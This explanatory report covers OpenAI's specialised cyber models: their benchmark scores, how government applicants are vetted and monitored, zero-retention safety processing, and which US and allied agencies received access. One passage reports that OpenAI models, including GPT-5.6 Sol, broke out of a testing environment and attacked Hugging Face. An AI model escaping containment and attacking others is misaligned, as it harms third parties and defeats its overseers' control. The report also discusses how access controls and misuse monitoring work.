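OpenAI did publish scores for a cyber model in June, with the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the model scored 85.6% on the CyberGym test, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gave 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model.

Wang, Shi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the CyberGym benchmark in *CyberGym* (2025), and developers other than OpenAI, including Anthropic, have reported scores on it. Axios wrongly called it "an internal benchmark", perhaps because OpenAI measured its June results itself.

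CyberGym consists of 1,507 vulnerabilities that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 open-source projects. For each one, the model gets a written description of the flaw and the program's source code from before the patch, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The test software runs this input on the old and patched versions, with added checks that crash the program when it misuses memory. The model succeeds only if the old version crashes and the patched one doesn't, which shows that it has triggered the right flaw.

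CyberGym's task is hard and its answers can be marked reliably, but it is much narrower than cyber defense. The model gets a description of the flaw that includes its approximate location, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw itself. It also doesn't have to take control of the machine or write a patch. The flaws are nearly all memory errors in C and C++ programs, so the scores are little evidence of how well the model handles problems such as weak passwords or badly configured cloud accounts. Because the model works from source code, CyberGym doesn't test the binary reverse engineering that OpenAI advertised in April.

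The differences between the June scores are small. If OpenAI ran the whole test, GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by about 57 flaws out of 1,507 and Mythos 5 by about 27. The improvement since the 2025 paper is larger, as the best result then was 22.0%, by OpenAI's GPT-5. Wang and colleagues found no strong sign at the time that models did better on flaws they might have seen in training. But the newest flaws in the test date from April 2025, so later models may have seen both the flaws and their patches.

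Small gaps between high scores are now a common problem. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, told a House subcommittee in June that many public cyber tests were approaching saturation. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, explained that scores are now so high that they no longer measure improvement meaningfully. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a test on 920 vulnerabilities that covers discovery, proof and patching, and is closer to what a government defender needs.

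GPT-5.5-Cyber's biggest reported gain was on an attack test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit that runs the attacker's own code. The model scored 39.5%, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not report how many of GPT-5.5's failures were refusals, so some of the gain may again come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

### Whether the flaws that AI finds matter

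Some security specialists doubt that these abilities are as new or as dangerous as the announcements implied. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller, cheaper public models, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Meserole told the subcommittee that the latest models continued a nearly two-year trend, noting that the Berkeley team had found 15 previously unknown flaws with models from early 2025. Reproducing a published example is easier than finding it, since the researchers already know where to look. But the 2025 discoveries are good evidence that AI was finding new flaws well before April 2026.

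Most flaws are also hard to exploit. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 attack widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers, for days. The model found credible memory errors but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI concluded that the main obstacle was judging which leads were worth pursuing. *Cyber Apocalypse Overblown?* (McCann, 2026) reported a study by the security company VulnCheck, which found that attackers had rarely used vulnerabilities discovered with AI. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Elze (2026) called Mythos "legitimately impressive" but complained that half the industry was forgetting how organizations actually get compromised.

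The usual reply is that speed is the real concern. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, acknowledged that Mythos did not introduce a new class of vulnerability, but said it could work with a speed, persistence and consistency that people can hardly match. According to the CyberGym paper, human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. The cost is also falling. Irregular found that each success on its longer attack scenarios cost 2.7 times less with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4.

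The argument from speed is stronger, particularly for agencies that are slow to install patches, because it applies to known flaws as well as new ones. VulnCheck's finding is reassuring about the first half of 2026, when developers and their partners were reporting many of these flaws privately so that software makers could fix them first. The finding is much weaker evidence about what will happen once attackers have similar models.

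Defenders are also becoming less able to rely on flaws being hard to exploit. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could combine them to corrupt memory and escape one of the browser's layers of protection.

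## How a government applicant is vetted, admitted and monitored

When OpenAI trains a model to refuse less, preventing misuse depends more on who gets the model and how they use it. OpenAI controls both through its Trusted Access for Cyber program. It published few details of the process in April, and most of the rules described here date from May to November 2026, when it was offering newer models. Agencies that applied right after the Washington event probably went through a simpler process.

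### The dual-track approach

Lehane defended two tracks in Washington in April, GPT-5.4 for general use and GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders. Axios described the tracks as versions of one model but didn't name them, which is probably why Claw Times mistakenly reported a broad release of GPT-5.4-Cyber.

Approval for the program gave members a middle level of access, which covered only existing models with fewer interruptions from the safeguards. OpenAI said at the launch that members had to go through further checks to get GPT-5.4-Cyber. An agency could therefore join the program without getting the model its staff had seen in Washington, so a report that a government "has access" may mean either that it has joined the program or that it has GPT-5.4-Cyber.

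In its April policy plan, OpenAI based these levels on the principle that more powerful or permissive models require stricter vetting, stronger security commitments and closer monitoring.

### Identity and evidence of defensive work

In April, individuals applied by verifying their identity online, and organizations applied by requesting access for a team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Willison noted that individuals had to provide a photo of a government-issued identity document, which a company called Persona processed.

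By August, organizations had to fill in a longer form. Applicants identify the organization and a contact person, describe their relationship with OpenAI and explain how they intend to use the program. The person submitting the form then shows a government-issued identity document and supplies basic company details. They also declare that the answers are accurate, that they have authority to sign for the organization, and that they will report any changes. A false answer is a material breach of the contract.

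An applicant's identity is easier to check than whether its work is defensive. To judge the work, OpenAI may ask about the applicant's cybersecurity capabilities, the tasks it wants help with and the account it plans to use. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an OpenAI help page from June, lists the factors in the decision as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. A purchase doesn't guarantee approval.

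The last factor is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise of clear, objective criteria, because somebody has to judge how much an applicant would strengthen the ecosystem. A national cyber center would do well on this measure and a small town probably wouldn't. OpenAI's guidance doesn't explain how much each factor counts or how much evidence is enough. Support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it, so applicants who fail can't find out why.

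Axios' anonymous source claimed that governments got no special vetting. The policy plan gives this claim some support, because OpenAI wrote there that it would admit government users by expanding the existing program. If the source was right, an agency needed more than official status to get in, and had to identify itself, describe its work and wait for OpenAI to decide. This has advantages, because criminals can impersonate officials and a genuine agency may employ attackers as well as defenders. But a process designed for businesses would poorly suit any agency that is unwilling or unable to tell a vendor which networks it defends.

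### Extra terms for governments

Government applicants initially had the same vetting and terms as other applicants, but by August the application form included additional rules for what OpenAI called Government Trusted Access for Cyber. Approved users may use this access only for lawful, authorized defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment, or infrastructure that a government has validated as protected. Contractors and security vendors must stay within that scope and may not use the access for their own corporate security or commercial products. According to OpenAI, governments also had a separate application route by the end of November.

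Customers have to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over a use of their accounts that broke the program's terms. The one concession to governments is that a government body is exempt if the law prohibits it from agreeing to this.

The terms forbid using government access for offensive operations. This ban is OpenAI's most direct answer to the problem that four of the Five Eyes countries place their cyber defense centers inside signals intelligence agencies. It only partly solves the problem, because the published terms don't require an agency to report the flaws it finds to the software's maker. A defensive team could legitimately discover a flaw in a widely used program and then pass it to colleagues who break into foreign networks. OpenAI would have little chance of noticing, because those colleagues could read the team's report without using its model.

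### What each access level allows

OpenAI gave its clearest account of the levels on 7 May, when it described three ways to use GPT-5.5. That account uses the terms penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and red teaming, a broader exercise in which they imitate a real adversary.

| Access level | Allowed uses | Remaining limits |
|---|---|---|
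| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | Programming and general work, plus defensive help such as checking whether software has a known flaw | Refuses to write a working exploit for a published flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Code review, malware analysis, binary reverse engineering, detection rules, and exploits that test a patch in a controlled setting | Declines to attack a live system |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorized red teaming, penetration testing and controlled tests of whether a flaw is exploitable | Comes with stronger verification, account controls and misuse monitoring |

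At both Trusted Access levels, OpenAI said it would continue to block malicious activity, including stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. It recommended the middle level for most defenders and the top level only for authorized work that still ran into refusals.

In OpenAI's example, a user asked two models to attack a live website, giving its address but no evidence of owning the site or having permission to test it. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tried it on a local test server. The request was worded the same way both times, so the difference came from which model the account could use.

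In August OpenAI renamed the levels as part of Daybreak, its wider cyber defense program. Daybreak Blue covers general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red covers the specialized cyber models. OpenAI has since added more steps, and as of late November organizations with Red needed another approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialized model. Individuals could apply only for Blue, and Blue users still had the standard safeguards on the general GPT-6.2 models. Within an approved organization, the standard safeguards apply by default, and an administrator decides which staff or projects get the reduced ones.

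An agency admitted to the program in April would therefore not automatically have the latest cyber model now. OpenAI is also retiring older models. It will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber on 1 February 2027 from its API, the interface that lets customers' own software use the model.

### Login rules

An attacker who takes over an approved account gets its privileges without being vetted. Attackers usually do this by phishing, which means tricking someone into typing a password or one-time code into a fake website. A phishing-resistant login uses a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine site, so a fake site can't collect anything the attacker could use to log in.

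From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required this protection against phishing for individual members who used its most capable and permissive models. Organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on system, which gives staff one login for all their work software, was phishing-resistant. Agencies would normally apply as organizations, so OpenAI was probably relying on their word that their logins were phishing-resistant.

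In August, OpenAI tightened the rule for individual members, announcing that all of them would need a hardware security key, a small physical device, from 1 September. Existing members eventually had until 1 October, according to OpenAI. A key stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Members who turn off the protection can lose their access and then have to verify their identity and be reviewed again.

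### Monitoring and loss of access

OpenAI's classifiers screen requests as people use the model. The policy plan also describes later monitoring, in which the company compares possible misuse with threat intelligence to identify known attackers and compromised accounts.

OpenAI can temporarily suspend API customers when suspicious activity passes a certain threshold. If the customer attaches an identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organization. Analyzing malware during an attack can look much like preparing one, so an agency that doesn't use identifiers could lose access for its entire team over a false alarm, just when it most needs the model.

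Besides suspending an account, OpenAI can block more types of request, reduce how much the customer may use, require a new login or move the account to a lower tier. Customers must immediately report any suspected theft or misuse of their credentials. Under the contract, OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund, so an agency that builds the model into its daily defenses would be wise to keep another way of doing the work.

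### Whether OpenAI can see an agency's work

Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no record of a customer's requests or the model's answers. An agency has a strong reason to want this, because a record of its work with a cyber model could amount to a list of unpatched flaws in government networks, and anyone who broke into OpenAI's systems might be able to read it.

OpenAI has a reason to want the record, because an attack may be visible only across several requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from an honest defender, but together they may suggest an attack.

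When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, it warned that permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention. It was particularly concerned about customers who used its models through another company's platform, where it might know less about who was using them and why. OpenAI didn't rule out zero retention, but it offered no technical solution at the time. An agency with a sensitive network had to negotiate, let OpenAI see some of its use, or do without the model.

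On 19 August, OpenAI proposed a solution called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Software examines related requests together while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. If the software detects a risk, it alerts OpenAI to the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal a decision.

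The rollout began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consulting firm Convective. When the software flags or samples a conversation, it places an encrypted copy in the customer's storage for 30 days, and the customer may not delete it sooner. The agency therefore holds the record instead of OpenAI.

Anthropic, by contrast, planned to keep business customers' data for 30 days when they used its most capable models. It called this essential for detecting attacks that span many requests, but expected the policy to be unpopular. It soon softened the policy and, like OpenAI, moved toward letting customers store the data, with a plan for companies to keep it on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

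OpenAI now requires Private Safety Processing for any organization that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. Trusted Access approval doesn't include zero retention, which customers must arrange separately. OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after written notice, and to keep encrypted logs of their content. It now also offers access through Amazon's cloud platform, but still approves each customer itself.

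This resolves much of the conflict for an ordinary business, provided the system works as described. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not yet public. The system is less clearly a solution for governments, which OpenAI didn't mention in its announcement. An agency with a classified network might object even to an alert leaving it. If an agency's own staff misuse the model, OpenAI has to decide how to respond based on a category and a severity rating, while the people with the full record work for the agency.

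### A hypothetical comparison

Suppose an analyst at a federal benefits agency wants to check a 1990s payment program whose source code nobody can find. The agency applies as an organization, describes the work and attests that its staff use a phishing-resistant login. After approval, an administrator gives the analyst access, and the analyst copies the program to an isolated machine.

Under the May rules, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access could help the analyst reverse engineer the program, look for flaws and test a suspected flaw on the copy. To test whether an intruder could get into the live payment system, the agency would probably need GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires further approval. It would also need permission from the system's operator, which could be a contractor. Before any of this, the agency would have to decide whether OpenAI may keep records of what the analyst finds.

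Suppose a small water utility with two IT employees hires a security vendor. OpenAI vets the vendor, and the utility never uses the model itself. The utility gets a list of flaws and perhaps some help fixing them. It avoids a complicated application but has to trust the vendor with information about its weaknesses. Its two employees may still have to install the patches.

The ordinary Trusted Access rules fit this second case poorly. They allow work on systems that the owner has explicitly authorized the user to test, which could include the utility's. But they limit the program to internal use and prohibit extending it to customers, so a vendor could reasonably doubt whether it was allowed to do paid work for the utility. By November OpenAI was directing vendors with such work to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. The government terms offer another route if a government has validated the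 utility as protected infrastructure. Lehane promised in Washington that companies like water utilities would benefit, but that depended partly on arrangements outside the standard program.

OpenAI's later *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for essential services, including water.

### Verified users and unauthorized tasks

OpenAI's vetting can establish that the analyst works for the benefits agency, but not that the agency has permission to test a particular server on a particular day. Human penetration testers normally work under a written agreement that lists the systems they may attack. OpenAI's published application steps don't require users to submit such an agreement for each target, and a model given only an internet address can't identify its owner.

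OpenAI acknowledged the problem in May, writing that broader access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had authorization. Its contract makes customers responsible for all activity under their approved credentials and forbids work on systems they neither own nor have permission to test. These terms should deter an agency or an established company, which has a reputation to lose, but they are much less likely to stop a dishonest employee who expects not to be caught.

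In August the company also advised customers to run cyber models in isolated environments, specify which systems and actions are authorized, and enforce those boundaries with permission settings. It encouraged them to use an automatic reviewer that checks certain risky actions before the model carries them out. These measures help guard against mistakes, including cases where a model acts outside its assigned task, but they do less against deliberate misuse because the customer defines the boundaries.

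Stolen access is a somewhat easier problem, and OpenAI has made more progress on it. Phishing-resistant logins block a common way of taking over accounts, but they don't protect an API key, the secret code a customer's software uses to identify itself. Someone who copies the key from a badly secured server can use it without logging in. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, which makes a stolen key much less useful outside the customer's network. An intruder already inside that network could still use the key.

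By November OpenAI had found a technical error in its identity verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. It didn't say how many accounts were affected or what the process had missed. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the vetting measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and that they add to the safeguards in the models and the screening around them.

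## What US federal, state and local governments received

No US agency appears to have publicly said it used GPT-5.4-Cyber to defend a network, and no news outlet appears to have named one that did. OpenAI named only one US government body as having the model, CAISI, which had it for testing. OpenAI was offering a successor within weeks. Governments later got offers of newer cyber models and, much more widely, access to general models.

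| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's dealings with US governments | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | OpenAI discloses that CAISI has GPT-5.4-Cyber | Test |
| 21 April | Demonstration to about 50 federal practitioners | Briefing |
| 23 April | Classified session for House Homeland Security Committee staff | Briefing |
| 27 April | ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API receive a federal security authorization | Permission, which each agency could act on or not |
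| End of April | OpenAI starts offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to federal defenders | Offer |
| 10 July | GPT-5.6 opens to federal customers | Access to a general model |
| Late July | Health department staff get GPT-5.6 | Deployment of a general model, according to one unnamed source |
| 3 September | $1 billion commitment and a pilot for state and local defenders | Offer and trial |
| 10 September | Government-wide price agreement | Offer |

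### The first weeks after the demonstration

A committee aide told Axios that the 23 April briefing for House staff touched on a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. Committee staff don't run the networks that cyber models would protect, so the briefing isn't evidence that the government was using such models.

Anthropic gave members of the same committee a live demonstration of Mythos on 13 May. An aide who attended said it showed how urgent it was to get the best US models to federal agencies, including "our civilian cyber defenders", according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. Lawmakers asked whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon was affecting access at agencies such as CISA.

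At the end of April, OpenAI said it was beginning to make GPT-5.5-Cyber, a newer model than the one it had shown in Washington, available to the federal government and its "critical cyber defenders", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*. In a policy plan published at the time, OpenAI promised to extend Trusted Access for Cyber to governments "at every level". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* listed intended uses ranging from national security missions to emergency management and benefits delivery. Neither article named an agency that had accepted the offer.

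OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure on 7 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). That was 16 days after the demonstration, so an agency that applied the next day would have had about two weeks to pass OpenAI's vetting, satisfy its own security rules and start work before the newer model was available. Most agencies that went ahead probably started with GPT-5.5-Cyber or something later, though this is an inference from the dates. A national security agency could also have used GPT-5.4-Cyber without announcing it.

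CAISI's early work on GPT-5.5 also consisted of testing. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced evaluation agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let CAISI examine models before their public release. The administration had pushed out CAISI's new leader after four days over past work with Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Sabin (2026) in *Future of Cybersecurity*.

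In June OpenAI told Axios that it was working with government networks and operators of critical infrastructure, again without naming any. By September it was reporting 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in Daybreak. It said these included defense and law enforcement organizations, so some government bodies were probably using its cyber program. It didn't identify them or say which models they had.

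### General models through a federally authorized service

The best-documented federal access is to OpenAI's ordinary models. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses the security of cloud services so that each agency can reuse the evidence. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, six days after the demonstration, that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had received FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level, which covers controlled but unclassified information. Each agency still decides whether to use the service.

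FedRAMP authorization concerns how a company protects an agency's data and doesn't make a model refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's announcement listed GPT-5.5 among the available models but not GPT-5.4-Cyber, so it doesn't establish whether agencies could have used the cyber model through the authorized service.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to selected partners, then made the model family generally available on 9 July. Federal customers got it a day later, according to a spokesperson cited in Nextgov/FCW's August article *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. Agencies could use it if they already had ChatGPT Enterprise through a federal program such as OneGov, which negotiates temporary discounts on technology for the public sector.

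An unnamed source told Nextgov/FCW that all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services had access to several of OpenAI's current GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, the most advanced. No report has named an agency with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. The department's security staff could probably use Sol to review code or plan repairs, but its ordinary safeguards would block much of the work OpenAI built its cyber models to do.

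Doubts about OpenAI's own security also remained after the authorization. In July, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, told a conference on 23 July that AI developers needed to put serious security resources into testing. He said of companies with the wrong approach, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." Agencies still had access to GPT-5.6 when Nextgov/FCW published its report.

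In September, OpenAI agreed on much broader terms with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a 27-month deal from 1 October 2026 that removes the monthly license fee of $15 per user and halves the price of usage. OpenAI extended the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. It said more than a million government employees already had ChatGPT and about 23 million people were eligible under the new terms.

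Under the agreement, OpenAI also now approves every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, the level of its cyber program with general models and fewer restrictions. In April, it reportedly vetted governments like businesses. Agencies must still request the specialized models in Daybreak Red and pay the standard commercial price.

OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that Daybreak was improving vulnerability research, malware analysis and the development of security tools for government defenders, but it named no agency and gave no measurements. It gave both for other kinds of work, saying, for example, that Georgia's Department of Revenue had cut the time to digitize a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. The security claim is impossible to check without agency names, but their absence is only weak evidence against it, because agencies may not want to publicize their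 security work.

### State and local governments

Axios didn't name the state governments that OpenAI was working with in April. The most concrete account of later use came after a July attack in which suspected Iran-linked hackers struck drinking water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 states, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In many cases the hackers locked operators out of their networks, and several places temporarily lost water.

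OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in API credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. It says teams used this support to check code and system settings, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked, while the water systems kept running. If so, OpenAI's models helped repair flaws, which is better evidence of their usefulness than a list of discovered flaws. But OpenAI is the only source for this account, and it doesn't name the utilities or say how many flaws the teams fixed.

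OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the $1 billion commitment on 3 September, speaking to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI wants recipients to use the subsidized access within six months. It is prioritizing water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software.

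The value of OpenAI's billion dollars of subsidized access depends partly on the prices it sets for its own models. Unlike a grant, the access can't help a utility hire an engineer or replace an old controller. The commitment is global, although it starts with American organizations, and OpenAI didn't say how much would stay in the United States or how much would go to training.

The pilot announced the same day is smaller and more specific. OpenAI is running it with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns thousands of state and local bodies of threats and helps them during attacks. An initial group of public-sector and water system defenders gets Daybreak access with guided training and hands-on assistance. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the pilot will last six months, so it would end around March 2027.

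MS-ISAC is part of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (2026), which said it would choose pilot participants of different sizes, regions and levels of experience, and would publish guidance and lessons for others. Brian Calkin, the center's chief technology and innovation officer, said AI "has the potential to be a game changer" and that the pilot would help the center understand how organizations could use the technology. The pilot therefore tests whether these tools help small public bodies.

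MS-ISAC lost federal support in 2025, when CISA ended its cooperative agreement with the Center for Internet Security and moved to grants, free tools and direct assistance, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*. The center warned at the time that the cuts would leave state and local governments vulnerable to foreign attackers. OpenAI's pilot adds a new service, but nothing in the announcements suggests that it replaces the lost funding.

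### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

While OpenAI was making its first offers, the Pentagon was arguing in court that the products of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, threatened national security. The dispute began in contract negotiations early in 2026. Axios reported that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon moved to stop doing business with the company and to make its own vendors do the same.

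Even so, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview by 19 April, according to two Axios sources, one of whom said that use was spreading within the Pentagon. Reuters covered the story in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* gave better evidence in May, reporting that the Pentagon itself said it was using Mythos to identify vulnerabilities. Nobody has publicly explained exactly what the NSA did with it.

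CISA did not have Mythos in April and got full access only in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). A US official said the White House's national cyber director had still not set clear parameters for using the model.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and the company challenged the designations in different courts. On 27 March, a judge in San Francisco blocked the government from following through on one designation, Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic largely won that case in August. The court held that the designation violated free speech because the government had based it on the company's public comments about safe uses of Claude, Mealey's reported in *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

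The other case went the government's way. The law in question allows an agency to exclude a supplier if this is necessary to reduce the risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product so as to disrupt its use. The agency must also find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the exclusion. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

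Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

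On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late 2026, one designation stood pending a possible rehearing, and a lower court had ruled against the other. The one that stood applied to the Pentagon and its contractors' work for it, and didn't bar CISA or any other civilian agency from using Anthropic's models.

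The majority's concern could apply to other vendors, including OpenAI, whose models also decline some requests and whose government terms prohibit offensive operations. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### How far the dispute helped OpenAI

Sabin wrote on 28 April that OpenAI was "capitalizing on the confusion" over who in government could have Mythos, and was quickly approaching federal, state and foreign offices about GPT-5.4-Cyber. The timing helped, because the Washington demonstration took place on the same day Axios reported that CISA lacked access to Mythos, and several of the guests may have worked for agencies that also lacked it.

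There is some evidence that Anthropic lost business. The State Department switched its internal AI system from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after the White House told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The directive is the most likely reason, because GPT-4.1 was an old model by then. In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that ChatGPT would soon join the Pentagon's AI platform. Both cases involve general-purpose AI, so they show little about demand for a cyber model.

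The advantage looks smaller for cyber work. The NSA used Mythos despite the designation, and CISA had it within about two months of the demonstration. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, was building systems that let operators switch between models from any vendor, even Chinese ones. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Sabin he was "zero percent concerned about politics". Google was also competing, and had a deal for the Pentagon to use its Gemini models in classified work.

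OpenAI's sales to government had other causes. It already had a federal price agreement from 2025, and its FedRAMP authorization depended on a new, faster process announced in March 2025. I therefore think the dispute mostly affected ordinary office AI, where an agency can replace one chatbot with another fairly easily. No source has named an agency that chose GPT-5.4-Cyber because it couldn't get Mythos.

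### From a reported flaw to a repair

An agency with access to a good model still has most of the work to do. It has to confirm that each reported flaw is real and decide which ones matter most. It then needs a patch, which may have to come from an outside supplier, and must test it before installing it on a system that people depend on. A model can speed up several of these steps, including writing and testing the patch, but people still have to approve shutting down a control system at a water plant, for example.

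Governments at every level are short of staff. By April, CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. In a 2024 survey that StateScoop cites, 80% of local government respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security said a city or county office may have one person handling IT or security alongside many other daily tasks.

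If a model gives that person 200 possible flaws and each takes half an hour to check, checking them all would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, before anyone repairs anything. A better model would produce fewer false alarms and could rank the results, but it might also find more real flaws. Utilities also need people who understand the physical equipment as well as the software, as Axios pointed out in September.

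When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, Axios warned that running such models takes a lot of computing power and that not everyone would be willing to pay for it. The September agreement halves the usage price for agencies. One search for flaws is not enough, however, because software changes and newer models find flaws that older ones missed. A small utility that relies on the six-month subsidy may have to pay for later searches from its own budget.

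Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told a conference in April that there would be a "near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged". General Timothy Haugh, a former head of the NSA, expected the poorest sectors to suffer most and said they would need federal help. OpenAI has acknowledged the gap between finding flaws and fixing them, and in September it published a design for using AI agents to prepare tested fixes for human review. Its announcements that month gave the numbers of approved organizations, eligible employees and dollars committed, but not the number of flaws governments had fixed.

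## What the Five Eyes and other allied governments received

Of the four US allies in the Five Eyes, Canada has the clearest arrangement with OpenAI, which has named Canada as a member of its cyber program for governments. OpenAI also claims a partnership with Australia. Britain had access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing. OpenAI's June list of partners did not include New Zealand. The best public evidence that an allied government used OpenAI's models to get flaws fixed comes from Poland and the EU, which are outside the Five Eyes.

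### Canada

In late May, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told reporters in Seoul that South Korea and Japan were joining Government Trusted Access for Cyber (GTAC), the company's program for public institutions. According to the South Korean news site DigitalToday, they were third to join, after the United States and Canada. Canada had therefore joined within about five weeks of the April briefings, which is the strongest support for Axios' report that OpenAI was trying to sign up Five Eyes members.

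Kwon said GTAC had its own procedure because public institutions often have different requirements from businesses. Axios' anonymous source had said in April that governments went through the same vetting as commercial customers. Both statements can be true if OpenAI created the separate procedure after the source spoke.

Membership doesn't give all of a country's agencies access to the models. South Korean institutions still needed individual authorization, and the same presumably applied in Canada. Kwon also said that members would always get the latest models rather than a specific one. GPT-5.5-Cyber was already available by then, which may be why no ally is publicly known to have defended a network with GPT-5.4-Cyber.

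Canada's access to Mythos, Anthropic's rival model, is better confirmed than its place in GTAC, for which the source is OpenAI. In June Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that the government had joined Project Glasswing and had Mythos through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Global News reported. The Centre is part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, so Anthropic was evidently willing to supply a defensive body within an intelligence service.

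### Australia, Britain and New Zealand

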